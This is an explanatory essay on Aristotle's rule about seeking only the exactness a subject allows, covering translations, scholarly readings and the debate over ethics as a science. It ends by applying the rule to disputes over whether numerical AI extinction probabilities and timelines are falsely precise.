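# Aristotle's rule on precision: seeking only the exactness a subject allows

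## What Aristotle says in the passage

The *Nicomachean Ethics* is a treatise by the Greek philosopher Aristotle (384–322 BC) on what it is for a human being to live well. In the third chapter of its first book, Aristotle tells his audience what kind of account to expect and lays down the rule that an educated person looks for as much exactness in each subject as its nature allows. Scholars cite the lines as 1094b11–27, after the page, column and line numbers of the standard nineteenth-century Greek edition. The Greek word for exactness is *akribeia*, which many translators render as "precision" or "accuracy". Anagnostopoulos points out in *Aristotle on the Goals and Exactness of Ethics* (1994) that Aristotle uses the word for several different things.

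Aristotle also wrote the *Eudemian Ethics*, which covers much the same ground as the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Most scholars take the *Nicomachean* to be the later and improved version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*. In both, he treats ethics as a practical study, which people take up to live better and not simply to know more.

Aristotle reaches the rule through a question about goals. He begins by saying that every skill and every inquiry aims at some good, and that some skills serve others, as bridle-makers work for riders and riders for generals. If there is one goal that people want for its own sake, and for which they want everything else, then knowing it would help them to live, as a target helps an archer. In I.2 he assigns the study of this goal, the human good, to political science, which decides what other sciences a city needs and makes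 laws about what people must do and avoid. (Bartlett and Collins, in their notes to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, prefer "political art", since Aristotle writes only the adjective *politikē* and the reader must supply the noun.) Ethics is therefore part of politics in a wide sense, and in I.3 he discusses how exact this study can be.

### The argument step by step

Aristotle writes that an account of the subject will do if it is as clear as the subject matter permits, because nobody should look for the same exactness in every discussion, any more than in everything that craftsmen make (1094b11–14). He gives no example from the crafts until I.7, where he reminds his audience of the rule and says that a carpenter and a geometer both study the right angle, but the carpenter only as far as it helps his work.

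He then turns to what political science studies (1094b14–19). Fine and just actions, he says, vary so much that they seem to exist only by convention (*nomos*, which also means law and custom) and not by nature. Translators differ over what varies. W. D. Ross, in *The Nicomachean Ethics of Aristotle* (1908), writes "variety and fluctuation of opinion", while Christopher Byrne, in his translation of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* (2024), writes "difference and variation" without mentioning opinion. On Ross's wording, the variation might lie entirely in people's judgments, whereas on Byrne's the actions themselves differ from case to case. Aristotle adds that good things vary too, because they harm many people: wealth has ruined some, and courage others. Courage can get a soldier killed regardless of anyone's opinion of it, so this example fits Byrne's wording better.

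Aristotle reports that justice seems to be mere convention, but he does not agree that it is. Terence Irwin's translation of the *Nicomachean Ethics* goes further, adding in brackets that the variation is "not a good reason" for the view, since goods vary in the same way. The remark has no counterpart in the Greek, but it explains why Aristotle mentions wealth and courage. Wealth sometimes ruins its owner, yet few people would conclude from this that it benefits him only by convention. Variation likewise does not show that justice is conventional.

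Aristotle draws his conclusion about method from this variation (1094b19–22). People who speak about such things should be content to show the truth "roughly and in outline", and where their premises hold only for the most part (*hōs epi to polu*, usually but not always), they should draw conclusions of the same sort. This relaxes two separate demands, one for detail and one for claims without exceptions. An outline leaves out detail, and in I.7 Aristotle describes his own definition of the human good as a sketch to fill in later. A claim that holds for the most part can be detailed and still have exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of poverty, isolation and dishonour, which normally stand in the way of virtuous activity and so of happiness. In special circumstances they do not, but the general point still holds. The restriction on conclusions is a matter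 of logic, since a speaker who begins from the premise that wealth usually benefits its owner cannot prove from it that a particular legacy is bound to benefit a particular heir.

### The key sentence and its translations

Aristotle has so far described the speaker's duties. At 1094b22 he turns to the audience, who should receive each claim in the spirit in which the speaker offers it. Aristotle's reason is that an educated person, in Ross's translation, looks for precision "just so far as the nature of the subject admits". In F. H. Peters's translation, *The Nicomachean Ethics*, the educated person requires "just so much exactness as the subject admits of". In the 1976 translation by J. A. K. Thomson and Hugh Tredennick, quoted on the website WIST, he is "never to expect more precision" than the subject permits.

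"Never more" and "just so much" state different rules. Somebody who asked for no exactness at all would still satisfy "never more", whereas "just so much" rules out too little exactness as well as too much. The Greek pairs *epi tosouton* ("to that extent") with *eph' hoson* ("to the extent that") and has no word for "never" or "only".

Aristotle's next sentence shows that the rule sets a level of exactness to meet, not just an upper limit. He compares accepting persuasive talk from a mathematician with demanding strict proofs from a rhetorician, that is, a public speaker. In Irwin's translation, the one is "just as mistaken" as the other. Demanding proofs from the rhetorician is asking for too much exactness, but settling for persuasion from the mathematician is accepting too little, which an upper limit alone would not forbid.

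Lucas Angioni, a Brazilian scholar of Aristotle, reads the lines this way and gives examples in *O ser humano cultivado (pepaideumenos) em Aristóteles* (2017). He imagines an arithmetician who finishes a calculation by remarking that 555 and 465 probably come to more than a thousand. The remark is true, but it is bad arithmetic because the arithmetician could have given the exact sum, 1,020. Angioni also imagines an orator who makes the opposite mistake, trying to win over an Athenian court with formal syllogisms and technical terms, without a single example or image.

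Strictly, the listener makes both mistakes, since it is the listener who accepts and demands. Byrne instead attributes one of them to the mathematician, who lays out a proof "in a merely persuasive way". The difference matters little, because a mathematician who offers persuasion in place of proof commits the fault that a good listener would not overlook.

Several translators use the word "probable", which may mislead a modern reader because Aristotle is discussing persuasion and regularity, not probabilities. Ross calls what the mathematician offers "probable reasoning", but the Greek verb, *pithanologein*, means to talk persuasively. Peters has "probable conclusions" where Aristotle speaks of what holds for the most part. That phrase describes how regularly a thing happens, without giving a number or referring to how strongly anyone believes it.

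Popular versions of the passage mostly leave out the mathematician. In one loose, widely circulated version, the mark of an instructed mind is "to rest satisfied" with the precision a subject admits and "not to seek exactness where only an approximation is possible". The earliest printing that WIST found dates from 1852. Robin Smith, a philosopher who has translated Aristotle, discussed a near-identical wording in a comment under Public Noises' *Aristotle and accuracy* (2009), and thought it wasn't a great translation but at least got the sense right. That seems generous, because a reader who knows only this version learns to accept approximation but not to refuse it where a proof is available.

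Smith was tracing a line that Aristotle did not write, which says that an educated mind is able "to entertain a thought without accepting it". It recommends open-mindedness and has nothing to do with exactness. Smith thought it came from the loose version, which opens with the same words. *Nope, Aristotle Did Not Say…* (2018), on the classics blog Sententiae Antiquae, follows Wikiquote in naming Lowell L. Bennion's *Religion and the Pursuit of Truth* as the first book to credit Aristotle with the line. The blog dates the book to 1989, while a reader of Public Noises dates it to 1959. MacTutor, the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics site, still attributes both the loose version and this line to Aristotle.

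### The educated person

To follow the rule, a listener has to know how much exactness a subject allows, which the rule does not specify. Aristotle leaves that judgement to the educated person, the *pepaideumenos*, whom he describes more fully at the start of his zoological work *On the Parts of Animals* (639a). He writes there that a person can be proficient in any science in two ways, by having scientific knowledge of the subject or by having an educated acquaintance with it. The second enables a listener to judge whether a speaker is explaining the subject well, "quite independently of the question whether the statements made be true or false". His example is whether a zoologist should describe man, lion and ox one after another or begin with what they have in common, such as sleep and respiration.

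Angioni clarifies the division of labour between the specialist and the educated listener. If someone says that cattle have six stomach chambers, only a person who knows about cattle can tell that this is false. But the early philosopher Empedocles held that the backbone is divided into segments because twisting broke it while the animal was forming, and an educated listener who has never dissected anything can object to that. On Aristotle's view, zoology explains a part of an animal chiefly by its function, whereas Empedocles explains the backbone by an accident. Angioni likens such a listener to someone who has taken a good course in the philosophy of science. He doubts that the listener could make this objection while knowing no zoology, and he notes that one person can be both educated judge and specialist, as Aristotle was. The educated person can still be wrong, since Aristotle describes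 his judgement with *eustochōs*, an adverb that comes from taking aim, which Angioni takes to mean a trained ability to hit the target more often than not.

In I.3 Aristotle adds that people judge well what they know, so someone educated in a subject is a good judge of that subject, and someone with an all-round education is a good judge in general. He thinks ethics requires more than education. Young people make poor students of it, he argues, because they lack experience of the actions of life, from which its arguments start, and because they follow their feelings, while the study aims at action.

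Aristotle gives an example of a lack of education in *Metaphysics*, Book 4 (1006a). Some of his opponents demand a proof of the principle that the same attribute cannot both belong and not belong to the same thing at the same time and in the same respect. Aristotle answers that not everything can be proved, since each proof would then need another behind it, without end. He writes that being unable to tell which things call for demonstration and which do not "argues want of education". He considers this principle the most certain of all, unlike the rough generalisations of ethics. So a demand for proof can be excessive even when the claim is not approximate, and the educated person judges what kind of support a given claim can have.

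This lack also does practical harm. In a passage of the *Eudemian Ethics* (I.6) that Angioni discusses, Aristotle complains about people who gain a reputation as philosophers by making arguments that are empty or irrelevant to the question. They deceive even experienced people who are capable in practical matters, because these people cannot tell whether an argument fits the problem.

Elsewhere Aristotle attributes the two faults to habit and temperament. In *Metaphysics* II.3 (995a), he says that audiences want what they are used to. Some will not listen to a speaker unless he talks like a mathematician, others want examples, and others expect him to cite a poet as witness. Some want everything exact, while exactness annoys others, either because they cannot follow the reasoning or because they find it petty, much as people think it mean to count every coin in a business deal. (The Greek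 word in the Logic Museum's text is again *akribes*, "exact", though Ross here translates it as "accuracy".) Aristotle says people must first be trained in how to take each sort of argument, since it is absurd to look for knowledge and for the way of attaining it at the same time. He adds that the minute exactness of mathematics suits only things without matter.

Both faults come up in the present dispute over forecasts of artificial intelligence. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability, and p(doom) is a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Speakers define the catastrophe differently, so two people who both answer "ten per cent" may be estimating the chances of different events. One way to check forecasters is by their calibration,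 the match between the probabilities they state and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains about seven times in ten. Critics of numerical AI forecasts accuse the forecasters of false precision, which means stating a claim more exactly than its grounds support. Defenders reply that someone who will say only that a catastrophe "might" happen is being less exact than the evidence allows, like an arithmetician who says that a sum is probably more than a thousand. Either side could quote Aristotle's sentence against the other, since they disagree about how much exactness the future of AI allows.

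## What exactness means and why ethics has less of it

How much exactness ethics can have depends on what exactness is, and Aristotle never treats that question systematically. He mentions exactness (*akribeia*) in passing in almost all of his works, and he applies the word to proofs, definitions, sciences, laws, sounds, the senses and much else.

### The senses of *akribeia*

The most compact of these remarks is in Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics*, a treatise on scientific proof, where he ranks sciences by exactness on three grounds (I.27, 87a31–37). A science is more exact if it supplies both a fact and the reason for it, rather than the fact alone. Earlier in the treatise he says that doctors know that circular wounds heal more slowly, but geometers know why. A science is also more exact if it leaves physical things out. Arithmetic is more exact than harmonics because it studies numbers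 by themselves, while harmonics studies them as they occur in sound.

The last ground for calling one science more exact than another is that it has fewer basic elements. Arithmetic starts from the unit, which has no position, while geometry starts from the point, which has a position. Geometry therefore needs an additional element and is less exact. This does not make geometry approximate. Anagnostopoulos notes that Aristotle considers it just as capable of demonstration as arithmetic, where a demonstration is a proof whose premises explain its conclusion.

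Elsewhere exactness means fineness of detail. Aristotle calls Phidias and Polyclitus the most exact of sculptors (1141a9–11), and Irwin (1996), in *A Etica como uma Ciencia Inexata*, thinks this is because their works are the most complete and finished. An exact account in this sense is the opposite of an outline. Exactness can also mean having a clear boundary. Aristotle thinks gentleness lacks one, because it is hard to fix how long, with whom and on what grounds a gentle person should be angry, and people who stray a little toward too much or too little anger still win praise. Finally, a claim can be exact because it has no exceptions, like the theorem that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles.

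These uses seem to conflict, since abstraction makes a science more exact while detail makes an account more exact. Irwin proposes that an exact account is complete and clear, so that nobody has to add anything or guess. The theorem about triangles meets this standard without any qualifications, but an account of a complicated subject needs enough of them to meet it. Anagnostopoulos doubts that all the uses share a single idea. Irwin's proposal explains most of them, but it explains less well why arithmetic is more exact than geometry, because a geometrical proof also leaves nothing to guess.

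Anagnostopoulos also points out that Aristotle applies the word both to the subject a discipline studies and to the account it gives of that subject. Many modern philosophers would object to calling a subject itself exact or inexact. The logician Gottlob Frege thought that no object could be vague, and remarked that he had never seen an indeterminate pea. Aristotle thinks that friendship and gentleness are themselves indefinite, and that any account of them must therefore be indefinite too. Anagnostopoulos argues that subject and account need not match so closely. An indefinite account clearly doesn't require an indefinite subject, since an author may give a rough sketch of a definite one to save time.

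According to Anagnostopoulos, the kinds of inexactness also differ in their consequences. A discipline is no worse for having more basic elements. A discipline without explanations is barely a science by Aristotle's standards, but his ethics does explain things, such as why cowardice is more opposed to courage than rashness is, and how people can act against their better judgement. Indefiniteness is more troublesome, because demonstration relies on definitions, and a thing without clear boundaries is hard to define.

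One kind of inexactness in ethics is lack of detail. Ethics aims at action, and people act in particular situations, so a fully detailed ethics would have to cover those situations. But statements about them could not serve as premises in Aristotle's syllogisms. Anagnostopoulos concludes that full detail would be a bigger problem for ethics as a science than the lack of it is.

### Three sources of inexactness

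Aristotle traces the inexactness of ethics partly to variation in its subject (1094b14–19), as when wealth or courage harms the person who has it. Irwin gives a further reason to think this variation is in the things themselves and not just in people's opinions. A rule without exceptions could still be true if people disagreed about what is just, since some of them might be wrong. But a simple rule fails if the same kind of act is just in one situation and unjust in another. Irwin suggests Aristotle may have in mind an example from Plato's *Republic*, in which returning what one has borrowed is usually just, but not when the lender has gone mad and wants his weapons back.

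The purpose of an inquiry also limits how exact it should be. A carpenter studies the right angle only as far as the work requires (1098a26–33). Irwin points out that nothing in the wood stops the carpenter from finding out how far a corner departs from a perfect right angle, but doing so would be a distraction. He uses two examples to distinguish this kind of limit from limits in the material. Phidias could not make as exact a likeness of Pericles in cake icing as in bronze, because icing does not allow it. An engineer at Ford who tried to match the precision of a Rolls-Royce would be making a different mistake, since the steel might allow it but the company needs many cars at a low price. Aristotle's talk of what a subject "admits" fits the icing better than the car, although his comparison with the crafts covers both.

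Ethics is even less exact about particular cases (1104a1–10). Aristotle says no craft covers them, and people must work out for themselves what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do. Irwin uses the calendar to explain the difficulty. "Every month has fewer than 35 days" is true without exception, but no help to someone who has to pay bills on the last day of the month. "Months usually have 31 days" is more helpful, though false of five months. The best solution is to list the exceptions, which is easy for months.

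Exactness is much harder to achieve in conduct. Aristotle thinks people should usually repay a debt before doing a favour for a friend, but that an obligation to a parent may come before the debt. Irwin argues that a rule listing every such exception would be very hard to learn. To apply it, people would also have to recognise debts, favours and family obligations, and anyone who could do that and had some idea of which mattered more would mostly reach the right answer without the list. Accordingly, Aristotle says that some subjects need more deliberation than others (1112a34–b9). Nobody deliberates about how to form the letters of a word, but people do deliberate about medicine, and they deliberate more about navigation than about gymnastics because navigation is less exactly worked out.

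### Claims that hold for the most part

"Wealth benefits its owner" is an example of a claim that holds for the most part. It is not true in every case, since some owners misuse their money and others, who may be excellent people, suffer violence because of it. Aristotle still counts wealth as a good. The claim therefore needs a word such as "usually", and the meaning of that word needs explaining.

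Irwin (2000), in *Ethics as an inexact science*, an English version of his earlier essay, distinguishes two readings of the claim that wealth is beneficial "for the most part". The claim may report a frequency, that wealth benefits more of its owners than it harms. Aristotle uses the phrase this way when he says that people go grey as they age. Or the claim may state a natural norm. Human beings normally have lungs that let them breathe properly, and Irwin points out that this would remain true even if most people lived in polluted air and had diseased lungs. Similarly, wealth might benefit a good person in normal conditions even if most owners were too foolish or unlucky to gain from it.

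Counting can settle the claim that wealth usually benefits its owner if the claim reports a frequency. If wealth had harmed sixty out of a hundred rich Athenians, the claim would be false of them. If it had harmed only forty, the claim would be true, but nobody would yet know why. The claim would only summarize past cases, and Aristotle distinguishes such summaries from scientific understanding. If the claim instead states a norm, it can belong to a science, because it follows from a general account of what is good for human beings. It also explains the exceptions as cases in which the owner's character or circumstances were not as they should be.

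Irwin thinks that Aristotle mainly has norms in mind. He points out that Aristotle offers no evidence that most people are good enough, or most circumstances favourable enough, for wealth to do more good than harm, and that this is far from obvious. The argument is strong, but Irwin admits that Aristotle never distinguishes norms from frequencies himself and that his Greek phrase suggests what happens most often. A norm is also harder to test, because counting cannot refute it. Anyone who asserts one needs a sound theory of what is natural, and Aristotle's theory led him to regard females as deformed males. Irwin cites this as a case where Aristotle's natural norm differs from the most frequent condition, and he concedes that it creates serious difficulties for Aristotle's view of nature.

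More recently, Hull (2022) develops the normative reading in *The Machines of Daedalus*, a dissertation at Northwestern University. Hull argues that a claim holds for the most part if it correctly describes how a thing's capacities develop under given conditions. On this account, wealth is beneficial because it frees people from manual labour, so that they can attend the assembly and read philosophy. Hull says that this is true even if few people are wealthy. That point does not count against the frequency reading, which concerns only how many wealthy people benefit. But Hull's account makes the norm easier to test, because it specifies what wealth is supposed to make possible.

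Aristotle holds that claims that are true for the most part can support proofs. In *Posterior Analytics* I.30, he writes that all reasoning starts from premises that are either necessary or "general" (G. R. G. Mure's translation of *hōs epi to polu*). Necessary premises lead to necessary conclusions, and general premises to general ones, as in I.3 of the *Ethics*. Only chance events cannot be demonstrated, because they happen neither necessarily nor for the most part. So "wealth usually benefits its owner" can serve as a premise in a demonstration.

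The logic is less secure than Aristotle suggests, at least when the premises state frequencies. Suppose that wealth benefits 900 of 1,000 rich people and harms the other 100, and that 50 of the 1,000 inherited their money. All 50 heirs could be among those harmed, so it doesn't follow that wealth usually benefits heirs. The inference works better when the premise states a norm. If wealth benefits good people in normal conditions, it benefits any heir who is good and in normal conditions, though someone still has to find out which heirs those are.

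Anagnostopoulos says that ancient commentators saw a problem with the validity of such syllogisms and that nobody has solved it. On his interpretation, Aristotle treats them like syllogisms about what always holds, while reminding his audience that they are weaker. This keeps the form of a proof but does not show that the conclusion follows.

Some ethical claims hold without exception. Irwin lists some that Aristotle accepts, such as that it is always better to be brave than cowardly. A brave act can cost a soldier his life and still be better than running away, so this claim is consistent with Aristotle's remark that courage has destroyed some people. The claim that courage leads to happiness, however, holds only for the most part. Irwin thinks that people who understand both claims will be more reliable in battle, because they will not be surprised when courage turns out badly.

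### The dispute over ethics as a science

Scholars disagree about whether a study with these limits can be a science, and Aristotle's statements about science differ. In some places he restricts it to what cannot be otherwise. Mendelsohn, in a University of Chicago dissertation, observes that this restriction is odd for a pioneer of natural science who describes nature as full of exceptions and chance. In the *Metaphysics* (1027a20–21), however, Aristotle says that science covers what holds for the most part as well as what always holds.

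Irwin uses the *Metaphysics* passage to argue that ethics is an inexact science. Biology also consists largely of claims with exceptions, and Aristotle does not think it unscientific for that reason, so exceptions alone cannot disqualify ethics. Irwin adds that ethics looks for explanations, as a science should, and that Aristotle claims to have found one of its first principles in his definition of happiness. On Irwin's interpretation, Aristotle is warning his audience in I.3 not to give up on ethical generalisations when they meet an exception, though readers often take the passage as a warning not to expect much from such generalisations.

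Anagnostopoulos agrees that exceptions do not rule out demonstration, but he does not claim that Aristotle uses demonstration in his ethical works. C. D. C. Reeve and Michael Winter have also defended the view that ethics is an inexact science. Devin Henry and Karen Nielsen edited *Bridging the Gap between Aristotle's Science and Ethics* (Cambridge University Press, 2015), a collection on the relation between the two fields.

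Chappell (2005), in *‘The Good Man is the Measure of All Things’*, argues that ethics is not a science, and that exceptions to its rules are not the main reason. In medicine, the doctor is the expert, disease and its treatment are the subject, and health is the aim. In ethics, the good person fills all three roles, as the expert in living well, the one whose life is studied, and the kind of person the study aims to produce. Aristotle calls the good person the "standard and measure" of what is noble and pleasant. Chappell infers that people show expertise in ethics by acting well, not by stating definitions from which others could deduce what to do.

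Aristotle himself complains about answers of this kind (1138b), which is a difficulty for Chappell. He says it is true, but not at all clear, that the right treatment is whatever medical science prescribes. "Do what the good person would do" seems just as unhelpful to someone who cannot tell who the good people are, and Chappell accepts that recognising them is not easy and is open to dispute. Chappell replies that people learn by imitating those who are better than they are, much as medical students learn by following a senior doctor.

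The disagreement between Irwin and Chappell depends on what "ethics" refers to. Irwin mainly discusses the theory Aristotle teaches in his lectures, which contains general claims and explanations. Chappell appeals to passages about practical wisdom, the virtue of a person who deliberates well. Aristotle does say that practical wisdom is not science in the strict sense, but these passages count against Irwin only if studying ethics and having practical wisdom are the same thing. Chappell thinks they are, since Aristotle says the purpose of the study is to become good. Irwin replies in effect that a theory can serve a practical purpose and still be a theory.

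Particularists instead hold that ethics rests on judgements about particular cases. Irwin attributes this view to Martha Nussbaum, John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy. Nussbaum compares ethical rules to summaries, valid only as far as they correctly describe good individual judgements. The best evidence for this reading comes from Aristotle's remarks on anger. He admits that no general account can specify exactly how far a person may stray from the right amount of anger before deserving blame, and he says that the judgement depends on perception (1109b, 1126b).

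Irwin answers that people may need perception to apply rules. Someone who has learned that it is wrong to humiliate an innocent person for a laugh will begin to notice when a joke would do so, because learning the rule has trained their perception. Irwin also points out that an incomplete set of rules can still guide people, so the gaps in Aristotle's account do not make his rules mere summaries. He concludes that these passages do not commit Aristotle to particularism, but he does not claim to prove that Aristotle rejected it.

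In *Particularism in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, Leibowitz defends a particularist reading that is compatible with Irwin's conclusion because he defines particularism differently, as the view that it is possible to explain why actions are right without principles that hold in every case. He compares Aristotle's students to native speakers, who can often tell that a sentence is grammatical without knowing why. Well-brought-up students can already recognise many right actions, and Aristotle's lectures explain what makes those actions right.

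Irwin's examples of claims without exceptions do not refute this. Someone can accept that it is always better to be brave than cowardly without knowing which actions are brave, and can accept a ban on cruel jokes without knowing what all right actions have in common.

### How much exactness a subject allows

These scholars can all accept that ethics should be as exact as its subject allows, but they disagree about how exact that is. Aristotle leaves the educated person to decide but gives no procedure for doing so. Variation in the subject doesn't settle the question, because the months also vary in length, yet a complete list of their lengths is perfectly exact. If nobody has found an exact account of wealth, that may be because none is possible or because nobody has looked hard enough. Aristotle believes ethics will always be inexact, but his examples of people ruined by their wealth or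 courage are consistent with either explanation.

According to Anagnostopoulos, Aristotle removes exceptions from claims about nature in two ways, by narrowing the subject of the claim and by looking for a cause that always has the same effect. Both are possible for claims about wealth. "Wealth benefits temperate owners in a city at peace" has fewer exceptions than "wealth benefits its owner". Further conditions would remove more exceptions, but Aristotle does not say when to stop adding them.

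The purpose of an inquiry might determine how much exactness is enough, as it does for the carpenter. But Anagnostopoulos finds it difficult to set the right level of exactness for a whole discipline this way, and he argues that practice sometimes requires more exactness than the most rigorous theory. For example, a navigator among rocks needs to know the ship's position more exactly than a geographer does.

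Hull doubts that there is a fixed limit to how exact ethics and politics can become. On Hull's reading, Aristotle's method is to compare the credible opinions on a question, including scientific discoveries, and work towards the best account of them. As people make new discoveries, they can repeat the process and make ethics and politics progressively more exact. If Hull is right, an educated Athenian could have judged correctly how much exactness the evidence of his time supported and still been wrong about how much the subject would eventually allow.

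## Whether probabilities and dates for AI are falsely precise

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreed. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post, which puts the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade".

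Cantrill (2026) argued in *The contagion of fear* that a technologist could hardly make a more extraordinary claim, and that the public should demand evidence to match. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected to the number itself, arguing that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job take it for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold does not object to warnings about AI that leave out the made-up probability.

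Cantrill's objection would apply equally if Hubinger had written that AI "may well" kill everyone. A claim can lack evidence without being too exact, and only Gold accuses Hubinger of false precision.

Hubinger's estimate specifies a fairly exact event and deadline, the killing of all humans within ten years. The number is less exact than it looks, because "more than 10 per cent" is a lower bound that someone could assert whether they thought the chance was 11 per cent or 90 per cent. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept the bound in its headline. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, changed it to a flat 10 per cent, a more exact probability than any in the post. Even so, anyone who says "more than 10 per cent" should have some reason for ruling out 1 per cent.

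### The argument against a number

The argument that such estimates are falsely precise has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A claim should be no more exact than its subject allows.
2. A subject allows a numerical probability only if there is a reference class (a set of similar past cases that yields a frequency), a tested model, or a forecaster with a calibrated record on similar questions.
3. Extinction caused by AI has none of these.
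4. Therefore a numerical probability of it is falsely precise.

The argument that probabilities and dates for AI are falsely precise starts from the half of Aristotle's rule that forbids too much exactness. Critics of AI forecasts usually make this argument without citing Aristotle, and they mostly try to show that the forecasts have no grounds for such precision.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) look in turn for each kind of basis a probability estimate could have. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

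A model can sometimes make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from how the frequency of impacts varies with asteroid size. Narayanan and Kapoor say this works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and government action, and nobody has a comparable model of those.

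The best-known forecasting records belong to superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that they proved well calibrated on questions with short deadlines and many precedents, which does not show that they can estimate the chance of extinction. In a 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor consider the best exercise of its kind, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

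Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that ordinary scoring cannot reveal when a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show, on a standard scoring rule, that the first is better. The number is so large mainly because few of the imagined questions concern rare events. If a forecaster gives 1 per cent to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1 per cent were right, at least one would happen about 95 times in 100. People can therefore detect such exaggeration by asking many questions about rare events, though they would still need a reason to think that skill on those questions carries over to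 forecasting extinction.

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) shows how much a model's answer can depend on which possibilities its maker has thought of. Grossi discusses a model by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, which lists four ways humanity might survive. Technical barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. Failing that, powerful AI might have goals that lead it to spare people, or people might detect and disable dangerous systems. Doom requires all four to fail, so its probability is the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated assuming the earlier safeguards have failed. Someone with no idea of these chances might put each at one half, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 per cent.

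There may also be ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. Adding one, again with a chance of one half, cuts the answer from 6.25 per cent to about 3.1, and adding four cuts it to 0.39. Grossi also notes that some methods of overseeing AI would themselves use well-behaved AI, so they could not work if powerful AI had the wrong goals. Allowing for this raises the original 6.25 per cent to about 9.4. The highest of these answers is 24 times the lowest, though the differences don't come from any new evidence about AI. Grossi concludes that the model probably cannot justify a specific number or even a range.

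In this model, unknown ways of surviving can only lower the answer, so they cast more doubt on a lower bound such as Hubinger's than on an upper bound. Grossi thinks even an upper bound would be insecure, because the unknown possibilities might affect the known ones. But the calculation starts every chance at one half because it assumes pure ignorance, and someone with evidence about how well current safety methods work would not have to start there.

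### What a credence claims

Defenders of such numbers reply that a credence is a degree of confidence, not a measurement. Someone can be 90 per cent sure they locked the front door without a record of how often they have locked it before. On this view, Hubinger's estimate describes Hubinger's own uncertainty and needs no reference class. If they are right, the premise that numbers need a frequency, a model or a record is false.

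Forecasters add that stating a number shows how a person's beliefs respond to events. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction at one in ten thousand and a pessimist puts it at 10 per cent. Then a cyberattack carried out with AI shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had thought such an attack very unlikely, might move to one in a thousand, while the pessimist, who had expected one, might move only to 10.2 per cent. Comparing the two changes shows where they disagreed about the world before the attack. Forecasters can also revise probabilities in line with the evidence when an event has few precedents. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 and at 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion.

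Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this reply. They do not object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events, or to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. They object to using these forecasts to justify policy, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a better justification than a forecaster's hunch. Yet they also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which compares two probabilities of an event they consider too poorly understood to quantify. A comparison is less exact than a number, and people can know that a bridge is more dangerous in a storm without knowing the risk in either case. But the comparison still needs supporting reasons, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave for a later essay.

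The Cosmos Institute worries instead that nothing could show a credence about extinction to be wrong. If someone's p(doom) is 30 per cent and humanity survives, that is consistent with the 70 per cent chance they gave survival. But a single outcome can't refute any forecast between 0 and 100 per cent, so people judge forecasters by their calibration over many forecasts. The Institute's objection is therefore that there is no such record for extinction forecasts, which does not show that credences are meaningless.

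The public may hear a credence as more than a report of belief, even if that is all it is. In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Valentine (2026) points out that most of the probabilities people meet, such as the odds in surgery or the chance of rain, come from some established procedure. When an AI researcher says "20 per cent", listeners reasonably assume that a procedure produced that number too. Valentine compares the researcher to a financial adviser who tells a client that the portfolio has a 0.05 per cent chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the guess was sincere.

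Valentine knows of no good short-term solution. A researcher can explain that there are no good models and then give the number, but others tend to leave out the explanation when they quote it. Maxwell's headline left out even the words "more than". The phrase "a small but serious chance" avoids suggesting a calculation but loses the estimate. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has tried giving the number with a disclaimer. Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that Hinton puts the chance at 10 to 20 per cent and calls such estimates "a wild guess". This is candid and answers the charge of false precision better than a bare number does, but it also confirms Gold's suspicion that there is no calculation behind the figure.

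### Forecasting smaller harms

Forecasts of extinction may have no track record, but forecasters can build one on related questions. The Forecasting Research Institute began publishing the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) in September 2026. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading AI models each estimate the chances of various disasters, and AIRO reports the median. The models search the web for evidence and give short reasons for their answers, and AIRO repeats the process every week, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

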